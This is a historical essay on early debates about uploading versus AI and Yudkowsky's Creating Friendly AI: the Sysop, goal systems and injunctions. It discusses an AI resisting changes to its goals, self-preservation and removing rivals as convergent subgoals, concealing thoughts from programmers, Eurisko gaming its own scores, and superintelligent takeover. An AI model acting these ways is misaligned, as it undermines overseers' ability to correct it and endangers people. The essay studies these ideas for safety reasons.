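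Lorrey wanted to screen candidates for uploading with lie detectors and something like an oath of office. Den Otter expected the really dangerous people to pass such tests. He also thought an uploaded mind's ethics might change unpredictably, so that even the kindest person could become a genocidal Power. He thereby gave up the usual reason for preferring uploads, that they start with human motives. But he planned to be among the first uploads himself, so he didn't need them to be good people.

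On trust, Yudkowsky answered that he would not rely on any mind unless he could see its source code. He wrote that he knew how motivation worked in humans and in Elisson, the AI he was designing in an essay called *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and that he would trust Elisson over himself. He also guessed that any organisation able to upload someone would pick a good-natured person like Lee Daniel Crocker, another member of the list. Lorrey quoted Crocker's reply, "I wouldn't trust me if I were them."

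Yudkowsky then argued that the choice between a human and an AI depended on how Powers develop. Perhaps a fully grown Power's character depends on how it began, in which case a good person might be worth the trouble of uploading. Or perhaps all Powers end up alike, and the main danger is that the first slightly superhuman mind runs amok before it gets that far. He worried more about the second possibility, which favours whichever kind of mind is more stable while it is changing, and he was sure that this was an AI. His confidence depended on programmers being able to read and understand an AI's code, which nobody had yet shown to be possible for a mind of human ability.

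### Whether uploading would come too late

On 22 July den Otter called Yudkowsky's approach "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He was surprised that so many fierce individualists were eager to put themselves at the mercy of a machine. In *IA vs. AI was*, Paul Hughes (1999) quoted den Otter and agreed. Hughes preferred intelligence amplification to AI, and said this issue had alienated him from the official Extropian movement more than anything else.

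Yudkowsky answered with the dates he would use in his plan, except that he put nanotechnology in 2015 instead of around 2010. He said that to get everybody uploaded together in 2060, den Otter would have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years, stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40, and stop dictators from uploading themselves for 20.

Den Otter corrected the figures, saying that he needed only the first wave of uploads, in 2040, so he had to prevent war for 25 years and hold back AI for 20. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's own dates left five years between nanotechnology and AI, which was plenty of time for nanotechnology to destroy civilisation if it was as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed. He thought people could hide from nanotechnology, or even fight it, but could do neither with a superhuman AI.

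The five-year gap was a problem for Yudkowsky, who admitted on 1 August that his own chance of success was falling to between 30 and 40 per cent. But den Otter's plan had to close a gap five times as long and also hold AI back. Even if uploading research went twice as fast as Yudkowsky expected, the first upload would arrive around 2020, at the same time as the AI and after the weapons.

Den Otter wanted uploading to come before AI. Because uploading was probably harder than making a conscious AI, he wanted extra effort put into it and strong discouragement for anyone trying to build conscious machines. When he joked that stopping Yudkowsky would not be very hard, Yudkowsky agreed that one bullet would do it, but only for a few years. He argued that you cannot steer a car by shooting out its tyres, and that the same bullet would also end his work on intelligence enhancement and AI motivations.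 He did not object to anybody working on uploading, only to deliberately slowing other people down.

Den Otter and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how uploading would work. Den Otter rejected scanning because he thought it would produce a copy rather than transfer him, and he wanted his brain to be replaced gradually instead. He expected to test the procedure first on animals and then on people who did not grasp its full potential, such as serious gamers. After uploading, he would run slow copies of himself, test changes on them, and delete or merge with each copy before changing himself. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind. He also thought that a crude, destructive scan would come first, and that anyone who uploaded without a superintelligence's help was volunteering for suicide.

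Max More took a position between them. He wrote that even very powerful minds should benefit from cooperation and exchange, and he did not think they would inevitably want to wipe people out. But he thought some might, so he agreed with den Otter that it made sense to meet them from a position of strength. He favoured augmenting human intelligence over building independent AIs because he had no interest in something better replacing him and wanted to become something better himself, in words Yudkowsky quoted. Yudkowsky said he had called only uploading a waste of time, not intelligence amplification.

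### Selfishness and survival

Den Otter thought a superintelligence would be rational and would therefore have no use for people. Humans would look slow, messy and predictable to it, as ants do to us. Evolution had given people altruism, honour and affection because they are weak and have to cooperate. A mind that could do everything for itself would drop these traits. It would get rid of people because they might produce competitors, who would reduce its control over resources.

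On 28 July Yudkowsky argued that evolution had put selfishness into the human brain along with honour and love, and that den Otter had given no reason why a Power would keep only selfishness. He agreed that a Power would discard the warm emotions, but he called altruism "the default state of intelligence". He meant choosing whatever is right without giving one's own interests special weight, rather than kindness. He thought selfishness was more complicated because somebody has to add it. He claimed to know how to program altruism into an AI, and asked how den Otter would program selfishness.

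Den Otter replied on 1 August, "Make survival the Prime Directive." His better answer was that a mind has to survive to do anything else, so survival was "an auxiliary goal, but one that must always be included".

Yudkowsky wrote this out as a general claim, that for every goal G, survival is a subgoal of G, and gave a counterexample. Someone who wants to maximise the sum of human pleasure might sensibly die in a raid on people who were trying to prevent it. He then listed the steps den Otter had taken without defending them:

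1. Survival serves most goals.
2. Therefore it serves all of them.
3. Therefore it is an end in itself.
4. Therefore it is the only possible end, and every other is irrational.

The first step is plausible, but none of the later steps follows from the one before it. Den Otter had already called survival auxiliary, so he and Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some further goal for survival to serve. Den Otter's goal was pleasure, which he considered the most sensible of several arbitrary options. Yudkowsky's was an unspecified good that he expected a superintelligence to discover. He argued that a mind with that goal has no special reason to preserve itself, because anything else with the same goal could pursue it just as well. He thought a purpose-built AI would serve his goal more efficiently and reliably than an upgraded copy of himself. If the AI killed him because it did not need him,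 he would not mind, since his survival would no longer serve any purpose.

That reply is consistent, but it was unlikely to reassure anybody who did mind. On 1 August Yudkowsky stated his position on humanity in similar terms. He put the probability that superintelligences would be benevolent at 50%, calling it a coin-flip because his estimate was 10% some days, 30% on others and 70% on others. Even at 10%, he considered AI to be humanity's best chance of survival. But he added in brackets that it was "not my job to care whether or not humanity survives". His job, he wrote, was to know whether he was rationally opposed to the people who wanted it to survive, and at present he was not.

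In another message that evening, Yudkowsky said he did not care whether AIs replaced people or uploaded them, because the first superintelligences would decide. He would oppose both anyone who tried to program human extinction into an AI and anyone who advocated human survival at all costs. So in August 1999 he wanted to create a superintelligence, protect it from interference and accept its judgement, rather than make AI safe for people. When he recommended AI to den Otter as the safer choice, he was arguing from den Otter's goals, not his own.

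He chose 50% because the evidence conflicted. He expected people to be "bugs" to a superintelligence, which would have none of the emotions that make humans cooperate. But he could not understand why, if Powers wanted resources, an older civilisation's Powers had not already expanded across the universe and consumed the Earth. Den Otter suggested that humanity might simply be the first intelligent species. He also thought that if superintelligences acted on reason, the estimate should be much lower than 50%.

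### September 1999

The September exchange began when den Otter (1999) posted a prediction, in *Artilects & stuff*, that humanity would split into "Cosmists", who wanted to build vastly superhuman machines, and "Terrans", who thought such machines too dangerous. He doubted that Asimov's laws would control an AI and said he would join the uploading team instead.

Yudkowsky objected that if an uploaded den Otter could keep any of his motives while he turned into a Power, then programmers could use whatever had preserved those motives to make a reliably benevolent AI. If nothing could preserve them, he argued, uploading would not help either.

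This argument moves too quickly from the first case to a benevolent AI. An upload might keep its motives because the technicians had copied a brain that keeps them, even if nobody understood how. Programmers building an AI from scratch would need to understand how. Yudkowsky could still have answered that technicians might upload someone kind and get a benevolent Power without any new theory, though this would not make den Otter the first upload.

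In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 18 September, den Otter returned to the subject of survival. He said that a superintelligence might well modify some of its emotions and add others, and that he was not claiming it would drop them all. But he argued that it would have to keep self-preservation, unless suicide was the meaning of life, because "You need to be alive to do things."

### The Sysop

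*Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000) reopened the debate on 12 March 2000 with a more specific proposal, a "Sysop Mind". A sysop, or system operator, runs a shared computer and decides what its users may do. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to do the same for every other mind.

He started from the belief, which den Otter shared, that nobody can coerce a sufficiently advanced mind. If all such minds end up with the same ultimate goals, people can't change that, and uploads will end up with those goals too. If their goals differ, programmers might be able to build a mind with "momentum", which would carry out its instructions "for lack of anything better to do" and would not have to be coerced.

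The Sysop's instructions would include offering people like den Otter the chance to upload and upgrade themselves, and preventing them from harming others. It would therefore have to stay more intelligent than any of the minds it policed. It would also need either far stronger physical defences than theirs or, more probably, control over their access to the outside world. In that case an uploaded person could act on the world only by sending requests to the Sysop, much as a program opens a file through the operating system. The Sysop would grant any request that did not break its rules. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone who did not want to harm other people would find this restrictive.

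He meant these instructions as a default rather than a final morality. He still thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover objectively correct moral decisions and act on those. If it found none, the instructions were meant to make humans as happy as possible. Even so, they were a large change from August, when he had wanted to leave the matter to the first superintelligences.

Den Otter admitted that the Sysop was better than nothing. He wrote that he did not trust AIs any less than uploaded humans, but that an AI has a mind of its own, so it is not simply a tool for overcoming human limits. He asked how list members would react if a government proposed to give everybody a chip implant that monitored their behaviour and corrected it before they could harm anyone. He thought most of them would be furious, and he did not see why the Sysop's greater intelligence should make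 such control acceptable. "Who monitors the Sysop?" he asked. He would support a temporary Sysop in an emergency, such as grey goo already eating the planet. He also suggested a compromise in which AIs would bring everybody up to roughly the same level and then shut themselves down.

Yudkowsky replied to the comparison with government that governments fail because humans have evolved to be corruptible. He argued that an AI would be no more likely to become corrupt than a robot is to lust after human women. This addressed corruption, but den Otter had also mentioned an ordinary design flaw that grew worse as the AI changed. Yudkowsky had considered giving the programmers an override but decided against it, because he thought the social anxiety it would cause outweighed the danger of doing without one. This was an odd choice, since an override would be most valuable in the cases den Otter was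 worried about. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers would instead have to get it right the first time, by which he meant that the design had to tolerate mistakes.

Yudkowsky also claimed that a Sysop that did not turn on people in its first few hours would be safe forever. Den Otter replied that those hours might be thousands or even millions of years to the Sysop, long enough to "mutate beyond recognition". He later added that the longer a mind exists, the more chances there are for something to go wrong, and called this practically a mathematical certainty. Eventual failure is practically certain if the risk stays constant. At 1% per century, the Sysop has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 centuries. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the total risk never exceeds 2%. Yudkowsky expected the risk to fall because he thought a superintelligence would finish all the reasoning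 relevant to its basic goals fairly early. Neither could know whether it would, but Yudkowsky's conclusion requires only that the AI's goals settle down, not that the AI never changes.

Den Otter also suggested building between three and ten Sysops and carrying out only the commands that won a majority vote, as with the multiple computers on a space shuttle. Yudkowsky dismissed this as thinking about AIs as if they were people, since a designer can do anything with one mind that can be done with several. A better objection is that voting makes a sound majority more likely only when each voter is more likely than not to be sound. If each of three Sysops independently has a 30% chance of being sound, the chance that at least two are sound is only 21.6%. Voting might still give some protection if the defective Sysops disagreed and blocked each other's commands, but copies of one design would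 probably share the same defect.

### Thirty per cent against a tenth of one per cent

Yudkowsky thought den Otter would want a Sysop even if uploading worked. If a thousand people uploaded and became Powers, and attack was easier than defence, as he expected, they would fight until one had everything. To avoid this they would need a peace treaty, and since no upload could trust another, they would need something impartial, a Sysop, to enforce it. Den Otter offered mutual deterrence as an alternative. Yudkowsky did not believe it would work for nanotechnology or for Powers, because whoever struck first would win.

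On 14 March he tried to settle the matter with two probability estimates. He gave a Sysop at least a 30% chance of working. Without one, he gave uploading at most a 0.1% chance of working for any given person, even if the technology existed. He compared the options to two boxes and told his readers to forget instinct and emotion and pick the box with the higher number. He wanted all the major Extropians to agree, because he believed the same action was correct whether people cared most about themselves, others or an objective good.

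A list member who posted as sayke favoured uploading instead, giving it 70% and the Sysop 0.1%. He admitted that he had made these numbers up, and asked where Yudkowsky had got his. Den Otter asked the same question. Yudkowsky answered that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". He based the 0.1% on symmetry, since if one of a thousand uploaders wins everything, each has one chance in a thousand.

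So the 0.1% assumes that the uploaders will fight. To see how much depends on this, let *p* be the probability that the group uploads before a war or somebody else's AI stops it, and *q* the probability that its members then keep the peace. If they do, everybody in the group survives, and if they don't, one person does. Each member's chance is then

*p* × [*q* + (1 − *q*)/1000]

The last term is tiny, so the chance is very nearly *p* × *q*:

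- With *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, which is Yudkowsky's case, it is 0.1%.
- With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.6, it is 36%, which beats the Sysop.
- With *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 1, it is 5%.

Uploading is the better choice if the group has more than about a 30% chance of both succeeding in time and keeping the peace. The number of uploaders hardly matters unless they fight.

Den Otter had earlier argued that peace was likely. He expected the new superintelligences to compromise, and thought simpler machines could keep them at the same level for a while, although he granted that sooner or later it would be "every upload for himself". But his main argument against AI makes a high *q* difficult to defend. If a rational mind must treat every other mind as a threat to its control, then a thousand rational uploads must treat one another that way. If the uploads can compromise, an AI might be able to compromise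 with people too. Yudkowsky's dates also made *p* low, because he considered a Sysop before 2015 a realistic possibility and simultaneous uploading of a thousand people by then unrealistic.

Yudkowsky's own figure in the comparison was also uncertain. When den Otter objected that a number from thin air could be anything, even less than 0.1%, Yudkowsky defended a range of 10% to 70%. He thought the absence of visible alien Powers and the limits of what anyone could know ruled out a higher figure. A figure below 10%, he argued, would require definite knowledge that stable goals were impossible or that superintelligences would acquire hostile ones, which nobody had.

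Ignorance does not justify a floor of 10%, though. A plan that needs four independent things to go right, each with even odds, has about a 6% chance of success, and nobody needs definite knowledge to say so. The rule would also help den Otter, because nobody had definite knowledge that a thousand uploads would fight. It would give them at least a 10% chance of peace, a hundred times the figure Yudkowsky gave each of them.

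Yudkowsky also compared how much matter each option offered. The Sysop offered a 10% to 70% chance of 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with, one person's share of the Solar System. Uploading offered at most a 0.1% chance, and perhaps only one in a billion, of having all 10⁵⁶. He meant the comparison to favour the Sysop, but somebody who only wanted as much matter as possible should still upload. Even with a one-in-a-billion chance, uploading yields 10⁴⁷ particles on average, while the Sysop yields an average of at most 7 × 10⁴⁶.

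The comparison works only if extra matter is worth less and less to its owner. Yudkowsky had said that someone with a thousand times the mass would not enjoy life a thousand times more. Den Otter doubted that anyone but a superintelligence could know this. But when Yudkowsky asked whether he would prefer a guaranteed six-billionth of the Solar System or a one-in-six-billion chance at all of it, den Otter chose the guaranteed share. He added that the odds were unrealistic, because his real competitors were a small financial and technological elite.

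### An argument that does not need selfishness

On 15 March Yudkowsky gave his fullest version of the argument from evolution. He argued that natural selection worked mainly on individuals, so humans judge things from their own point of view and bend their reasoning in their own favour. An AI has not been shaped this way, so unless somebody builds the bias in, it is as likely to favour den Otter, or a quark, as itself. He thought den Otter was expecting a human failing in a machine that had no reason to have it.

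Den Otter replied on 18 March with an argument that did not depend on evolved selfishness. A system with no goals will do nothing, but a system with any goal has to keep existing to pursue it, so it will protect itself. It will be safer the more control it has over its surroundings. Other intelligent beings reduce that control, so it will rank them by how useful or dangerous they are and treat them accordingly. Yudkowsky was right that an AI would not inherit human selfishness, but a machine without it could still protect itself and remove its rivals because that helped it reach some other goal. Later writers developed the same reasoning under the name instrumental convergence.

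Yudkowsky's second, much stronger reply was that a subgoal cannot override the goal it serves. If the Sysop's goal is to protect people, killing them to keep itself safe would defeat the purpose of staying safe. He compared this to an operating system that exists to run programs but deletes them all because it does not trust them. He also thought a Power could build software so secure that even a larger Power could not break out of it, which would let the Sysop share the Solar System with uploads without any risk to itself.

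This reply depends on the AI having the right goal. Yudkowsky had acknowledged this on 13 March, when he wrote that destroying humans because they might threaten the goal of manufacturing shoes could be a "valid" chain of logic. Den Otter agreed that a Sysop which kept its original instructions would presumably cause no trouble. But he argued that it might lose them through a glitch or for some reason nobody had yet imagined, and that wiping out humanity could then be a sensible way to pursue whatever goals it had acquired. Yudkowsky accepted that other ultimate goals might interfere, and rejected only the idea that the need to survive would.

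By then den Otter and Yudkowsky disagreed about much less than their tone suggested. Both believed that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone, and that one that kept the right goals would not. They still disagreed about whether programmers could choose an AI's goals and make them last. Den Otter did not think programmers could be relied on to do this, while Yudkowsky had said he would take responsibility for getting the basics right.

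The same question applies to uploads, and den Otter had no better answer for them. An upload that improves itself also rewrites the system that holds its goals. Yudkowsky thought this would be riskier for a human mind, since the brain did not evolve to tolerate changes to its architecture. He considered insanity far more likely in an upload than in a well-designed AI. His comparison was a guess, since nobody had seen either kind of mind rewrite itself. But den Otter had told Lorrey at the start that an upload's ethics could change completely.

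In July 1999 he wrote that he was no longer the person he had been at two, five or twelve, but still considered himself the same man. He could accept a complete change of personality as long as he stayed conscious and reasonably in control while it happened. But everyone outside the group would have to live with whatever he became.

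## Creating Friendly AI (2001): the first full design

By March 2000 Yudkowsky had told den Otter that programmers would have to get a superintelligence's basic goals right the first time. That September he began writing about the subject for *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his essay on AI design, and expected the addition to be small. On 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), he announced that it had grown to more than twice the length of the rest of the essay, and he released it for comment. Ray Kurzweil's website published a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), on 3 May. The finished book, *Creating Friendly AI*, followed on 15 June.

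In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly" to describe how an AI behaves towards people, whatever goes on inside it. He separated getting particular decisions right, which he called content, from building an AI that can learn what is Friendly and wants to learn it. He expected programmers to make mistakes about content, so he concentrated on a structure that would let the AI find and repair them. For content, he assumed that an AI should respect what individuals want. It should avoid causing pain, death or change that people have not chosen, try to address these when it sees them, and try to fulfil people's requests.

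### Neither rebellion nor kindness comes free

Yudkowsky first tried to stop readers from picturing an AI as a kind of person. He had already told den Otter that an AI would not inherit human selfishness, and in the book he extended the argument to resentment, ambition and loyalty. These depend on evolved brain machinery with many parts that must work together, so they will not appear in a program by accident. *What is Friendly AI?* compares such an accident to pepperoni pizza growing on palm trees.

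Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that somebody punches on the nose. A person would want to hit back at once. A young AI might notice only that a fist had bumped into its nose, and decide to stand somewhere else next time. If it knew a little more about people, it might ask whether the punch was necessary and whether it should punch itself on the nose every so often. To think of hitting back, it would have to work out that the person meant to harm it in particular, and that retaliation makes further attacks less likely.

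A clever AI could work out that retaliation sometimes served its goals. People told Yudkowsky that it would then turn retaliation into an instinct, because instincts act faster. He answered that the AI would respond perhaps 1% faster at best, but would also hit people when its goals gave it no reason to, so the instinct would serve those goals worse overall. He used retaliation to represent all the human motives that people expected AIs to develop, including selfishness and the wish to rebel.

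By the same reasoning, an AI would not automatically be kind. Human friends often stay loyal even when they gain nothing from it, and Yudkowsky suspected that evolution had favoured this. An AI whose goal was to build a 200-foot cheesecake would also form alliances with people, because they could help it or hurt it. But once it could safely ignore them, it would have no reason to keep the alliance. Treating AIs well and hoping for gratitude was therefore not enough. If programmers wanted an AI to keep its goodwill after it became powerful, they would have to design that goodwill into it.

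The argument is convincing for a mind that programmers design piece by piece, but weaker for one that learns its behaviour from people. Yudkowsky noted this exception in a footnote, writing that a fairly stupid AI might get the idea of punching back from human literature, though it might instead try to strangle its attacker or burst into tears. Today's language models learn from human writing, so they can pick up human patterns of behaviour that no programmer chose to include.

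### Where a subgoal gets its value

An AI of this design has one supergoal, Friendliness. Everything else it wants is a subgoal, whose value depends entirely on how much the AI expects it to help. Yudkowsky gave an example with numbers:

- The AI scores a future in which it does A at 23.75, and one in which it does not at 8.94. Doing A is worth the difference, 14.81.
- Another event, E, has an 83% chance of leading to A. It is worth 83% of 14.81, or 12.29.
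- The AI then learns something that lowers its score for A to 19. Doing A is now worth 10.06, and the value of E falls to 8.35 without anybody having edited it.

If A became worthless, E would lose its value too, unless it served some other purpose.

Programmers who wanted an AI to concentrate on improving itself might be tempted to make self-improvement a supergoal. Yudkowsky told them to ask why they wanted it. Their reason was that a more capable Friendly AI could do more for people, and the AI could improve itself for the same reason. It would then see no value in an improvement that made it less Friendly.

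Yudkowsky used a city's traffic controller to show what happens when programmers leave out the reason for a goal. A Friendly controller reduces congestion because people want to arrive on time. If programmers instead make smooth traffic the supergoal, the controller might start running over pedestrians to raise average speeds. It would do this without malice, because nobody had given it a reason to avoid harming them.

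Yudkowsky claimed that his kind of goal system could do anything a looser one could, and that a well-designed AI using it would never run more than 1% slower. He offered these claims as a challenge to other designers, without proof.

### Goals that can be wrong

The supergoal is harder to change because it cannot draw its value from a higher goal. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of an AI in a car factory whose absolute supergoal is to paint cars green. When the factory decides it wants red cars, the AI predicts that changing its goal would lead it to paint cars red. Red cars have no value under its present goal, so it resists the change, along with any attempt to make the goal less absolute. A weak AI would not resist successfully, but programmers would have to correct the goal before the AI became able to stop them.

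Yudkowsky's remedy was to treat the supergoal as a hypothesis. The AI would believe that green was probably the right colour, that this belief came from the programmers, and that they might be wrong. He called this "external reference semantics" because the goal refers to something outside the AI's current description of it.

The AI then treats what the programmers say as evidence about the goal. When a programmer types "the sky is blue", the AI can estimate how likely he is to know this, rather than store it as certain, and revise its belief when he adds the next day that the sky is a different colour at night. It can treat statements about its goals the same way.

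Yudkowsky worked through the arithmetic for the statement "curiosity leads to discoveries", to which the AI at first gives a probability of 10%. Imagine 100,000 possible worlds:

- The statement is true in 10,000 of them, and in 9,000 of those a programmer says so.
- It is false in 90,000, and in only 9 of those does a programmer mistakenly say that it is true.

Once the AI hears the statement, it must be in one of 9,009 worlds, and the statement is true in 9,000 of them. The probability rises from 10% to 99.9%.

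The result depends mostly on the small number of mistakes. If programmers wrongly said "true" in 1% of the 90,000 worlds, the result would be 91%, and at 5% it would be 67%. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made up his numbers, but he drew from them the practical rule that programmers must not exaggerate. If one in five of the things they call 99% certain turns out to be false, the AI will learn to read "99%" as "80%".

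The same method shows when the car-painting AI would accept a correction. Suppose it is 90% sure that green is right. It thinks programmers would ask for red 90% of the time if red were right, and 1% of the time if green were. A request for red raises the probability of red from 10% to 91%, so the AI willingly changes colour. But if it had started 99.99% sure of green, the same request would leave it 99% sure, and it would keep painting cars green. Programmers can correct such an AI only while it remains uncertain and thinks they know better.

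Yudkowsky wanted the AI's deference to its programmers to end eventually, because he hoped for an AI that would do the right thing even if every programmer was wrong. Such an AI would need some way to check what they had told it. It could use a camera to check whether the sky is blue, but not whether people's wishes matter more than their happiness.

### Asking why the goals were given

Yudkowsky's answer was to have the AI study where the programmers' statements came from. According to a summary of the book on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, the AI would learn "shapers", Yudkowsky's term for the principles behind people's moral judgements, such as treating people equally. It could then guess what the programmers would say about a new case and notice when one of their answers did not fit. Suppose they tell the AI to help everyone who asks, and later tell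 it to ignore left-handed people. If it has learned that they believe in equal treatment, it can suspect that the later instruction is a mistake.

With what Yudkowsky called "causal validity semantics", the AI would ask the same kind of question about its own design, looking for the cause of each part of its goal system and asking whether that cause ought to count. A programmer's considered opinion would count, but a typing error or a bit flipped by stray radiation would not. In the simplest lesson, a programmer notices and corrects his own spelling mistake, from which the AI can learn that the original word was a slip. In later lessons, the programmer corrects a mistake in his thinking. An AI that had learned this thoroughly might find an error in the idea of shapers, or even in the basic design of its goal system.

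The AI would still have to use its present goals to judge whether those goals had a good origin. Yudkowsky acknowledged that some circularity might be unavoidable, and he wanted the goal system as a whole to pass when judged by its own standards. But an AI devoted to green cars could pass too, since its standards would favour that devotion. An AI can find its errors this way only if its standards are already good enough to recognise them. Yudkowsky called this minimum the seed of Friendliness, and programmers would have no obvious way to tell whether an AI had it.

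### Rules for a mind that may be mistaken

Yudkowsky also wanted a young AI to follow some rules even when it saw no need for them. He called these rules injunctions and compared them to the habit of leaving for the airport 30 minutes early. The traveller usually wastes the half hour, but he cannot foresee everything that might delay him, and if he arrives late he loses his ticket and perhaps the day.

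An ethical injunction has no exceptions. It makes sense when an AI that thinks it has found an exception is more likely to be wrong than right. Yudkowsky's main example was the rule that an AI should never try to conceal its actions or thoughts from its programmers. Concealment might occasionally be justified, for instance if a programmer was about to damage the AI's goals by mistake. But a fault in the AI could also lead it to conclude that concealment was justified.

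Some invented figures show how strong this argument can be. Suppose one AI in a hundred has a fault, half of the faulty ones decide to deceive their programmers, and one sound AI in ten thousand decides to do so for a good reason. Then 98% of the AIs that decide to deceive are faulty. An AI that understands this should distrust its own decision to deceive, however good its reasoning seems to be.

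Yudkowsky thought the injunction could not last forever, because a mature superintelligence might have good reasons to hide something. But a young AI that decided it was mature enough to drop the rule would probably have gone wrong. He thought the rule could safely lapse once the AI had transhuman intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error", since an AI would lack the human tendency to overestimate itself. But an AI without that tendency might still overestimate its abilities if it had tested itself only on easy problems.

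He recognised that an AI with bad goals would probably ignore the injunction. The injunction was mainly useful to an AI that was still Friendly and wanted to guard against what it might become. Such an AI could agree to copy its thoughts, in a form people could read, to storage it could not alter. If a later version began planning to hide something, the record would contain the plan before the AI could carry it out.

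### An AI that can rewrite itself

An AI that can change any line of its own code can remove any safeguard it does not want. Yudkowsky wrote that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," so he wanted safeguards that the AI would restore if somebody removed them. He compared these to a fast method of sorting data. If someone replaced that method with a slow one and deleted all memory of the original, the AI would eventually invent a fast method again because it needs one. But if programmers forced the AI to believe that the sky is green, a mature AI would find and correct the error.

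Yudkowsky thought that a Friendly AI would agree to restrictions on itself. If programmers asked it about some other AI that was new and untested, it would presumably recommend safeguards. It would have no special attachment to itself, so it should recommend the same safeguards for itself. It might accept one that hampered it slightly but would greatly hamper an unfriendly version of it.

In March 2000 Yudkowsky had decided against giving programmers an override for the Sysop. In the book, the programmers of a young AI would watch its thoughts, compare its idea of Friendliness with their own and correct it, all with the AI's consent. The Alignment Forum summary also describes a "controlled ascent", in which the AI agrees to delay a hard takeoff while the programmers catch up.

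A mature AI would test whether its Friendliness was robust by holding what Yudkowsky called wisdom tournaments. It would imagine itself with faulty hardware, false information or even an instinct to kill, and see whether it would still come out Friendly. A simulated hostile AI might escape, and Yudkowsky was not sure how to prevent this. His best idea was for the real AI to imagine the simulated AI's thoughts itself, so that it could see every one and stop in time. He wanted one layer of protection that could handle problems twice as bad as expected, and another for problems ten times as bad. If the weaker layer ever failed, the AI should give up the tournaments, perhaps permanently.

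All of these measures need the AI's cooperation. They could help a mostly Friendly AI deal with small faults and future dangers, but they offer little protection against an AI that has the wrong goals from the start.

### Goldbach's conjecture

Marvin Minsky heard Yudkowsky speak about Friendly AI in 2000, at a meeting of Drexler's Foresight Institute. In a message of 24 October, Yudkowsky recalled Minsky saying that an AI asked to solve Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers unproved since 1742, might wipe everybody out to stop them from interfering with its work. Yudkowsky wrote that Minsky was "still at the subgoal-stomping-on-a-supergoal stage" and that he had written Minsky off unless something new came up.

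A subgoal stomp occurs when an AI pursues a step towards its goal in a way that defeats the goal. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, and the AI turns all the matter in the Solar System into computers, killing everyone.

Yudkowsky thought that this could happen to an AI with the right supergoal only if it failed to think far enough ahead. Such an AI wants to solve the problem because a person asked it to, but overlooks that the person will be dead before he can read the answer. Yudkowsky compared this to putting on shoes before socks. He suggested that the AI use quick checks to identify which actions to examine carefully. People know without much thought that dropping a refrigerator out of a third-storey window needs more care than opening a bottle of Coke. An AI could use the mass of the material an action affects as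 a warning sign. He also argued that an AI clever enough to rebuild the Solar System would notice that people live in it, and that programmers would see many harmless mistakes of this kind in the laboratory first.

But programmers might make solving the problem the AI's supergoal. Thinking ahead would not help then, because the AI would have no reason to prevent the deaths it foresaw. Yudkowsky agreed that this could end in catastrophe and called building such an AI "sheer gibbering stupidity."

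Minsky's warning applies to an AI that careless people might build, though not to the one Yudkowsky wanted to build. Yudkowsky complained that turning a subgoal into a supergoal was among the most common suggestions he heard from people who wanted to control AIs. If so many people were ready to make that mistake, he should not have dismissed someone who warned about it.

By this time he had also accepted much of den Otter's argument that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and control its surroundings. He listed "convergent subgoals", which serve many different supergoals. One was turning all available matter into computers or machinery. An AI would do this even if it helped only slightly, unless it placed some value on what was already there. He called this the main reason the first superintelligence had to be Friendly. He still denied that a convergent subgoal could override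 the supergoal it served.

### Wireheading

Wireheading is named after the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centre. An AI does the equivalent when it manipulates its own success signal and neglects what the signal was supposed to measure. Eurisko, the self-modifying program that Yudkowsky had admired in his plan of 2000, had done something similar. Its rules earned scores for useful discoveries, and one rule reached nearly the maximum of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat, Eurisko's author, eventually protected a small part of the program from changes by the rest.

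Yudkowsky thought this would work for early AIs, but not for one that could redesign itself completely. Some critics went further and said every mind's real goal is its own signal of success. On their view, an AI with a pleasure counter would use up whole solar systems to store larger and larger numbers. Yudkowsky replied that if a signal always replaces the thing it measures, the AI should also lose interest in the counter and simply believe the number was large.

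His better reply was that an AI chooses between futures by the goals it has now. Suppose its goal is for people to be well, and it foresees a future in which its counter shows an enormous number but nobody is well. That future is bad by its present goal, so the AI should avoid it. For the same reason, a parent might refuse a drug that would make him blissfully indifferent to his children.

Yudkowsky's reply works only if the AI's goal concerns the outside world. If programmers build an AI to increase a counter, its goal is to increase the counter, and it has no reason to treat tampering as a fault. Eurisko's rules were in a similar position because the program judged them by their scores. The reply explains why an AI that cares about people would not wirehead, but programmers still have to make it care about people, and they can give it only signals to learn from.

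### Goertzel's slow growth and Hibbard's smiling faces

Ben Goertzel, then at the AI company Webmind, had exchanged comments on Friendly AI with Yudkowsky before the book appeared. According to Yudkowsky in October 2000, Goertzel expected a Friendly AI to become more intelligent slowly while still working within a human economy, so people would have time to notice its faults and it would need their cooperation. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that its intelligence would increase very fast, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for that case.

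In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued for overdesign using the example of a toll bridge. Someone estimating the bridge's income should cautiously assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a designer of Friendly AI should assume that the AI will become superintelligent within weeks or hours and have its own nanotechnology, and that nobody will get a second chance. An AI that stayed Friendly under those conditions could probably also run a city's traffic lights, just as a bridge built for tanks can carry a minivan.

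The comparison leaves out that, during a slower rise, programmers could watch an AI at work, find its faults and change the design. Goertzel expected to learn about an AI's values this way. A team that prepares only for a sudden takeoff has to solve in theory what it might otherwise solve by trial and error, and it has few alternatives if a theoretical solution is impossible. Goertzel nevertheless called the book "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", and Yudkowsky printed the remark at the front.

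Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made a rival proposal in 2001. He wanted machines whose basic emotion was love for all humans. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into the values of more powerful machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when people were unhappy.

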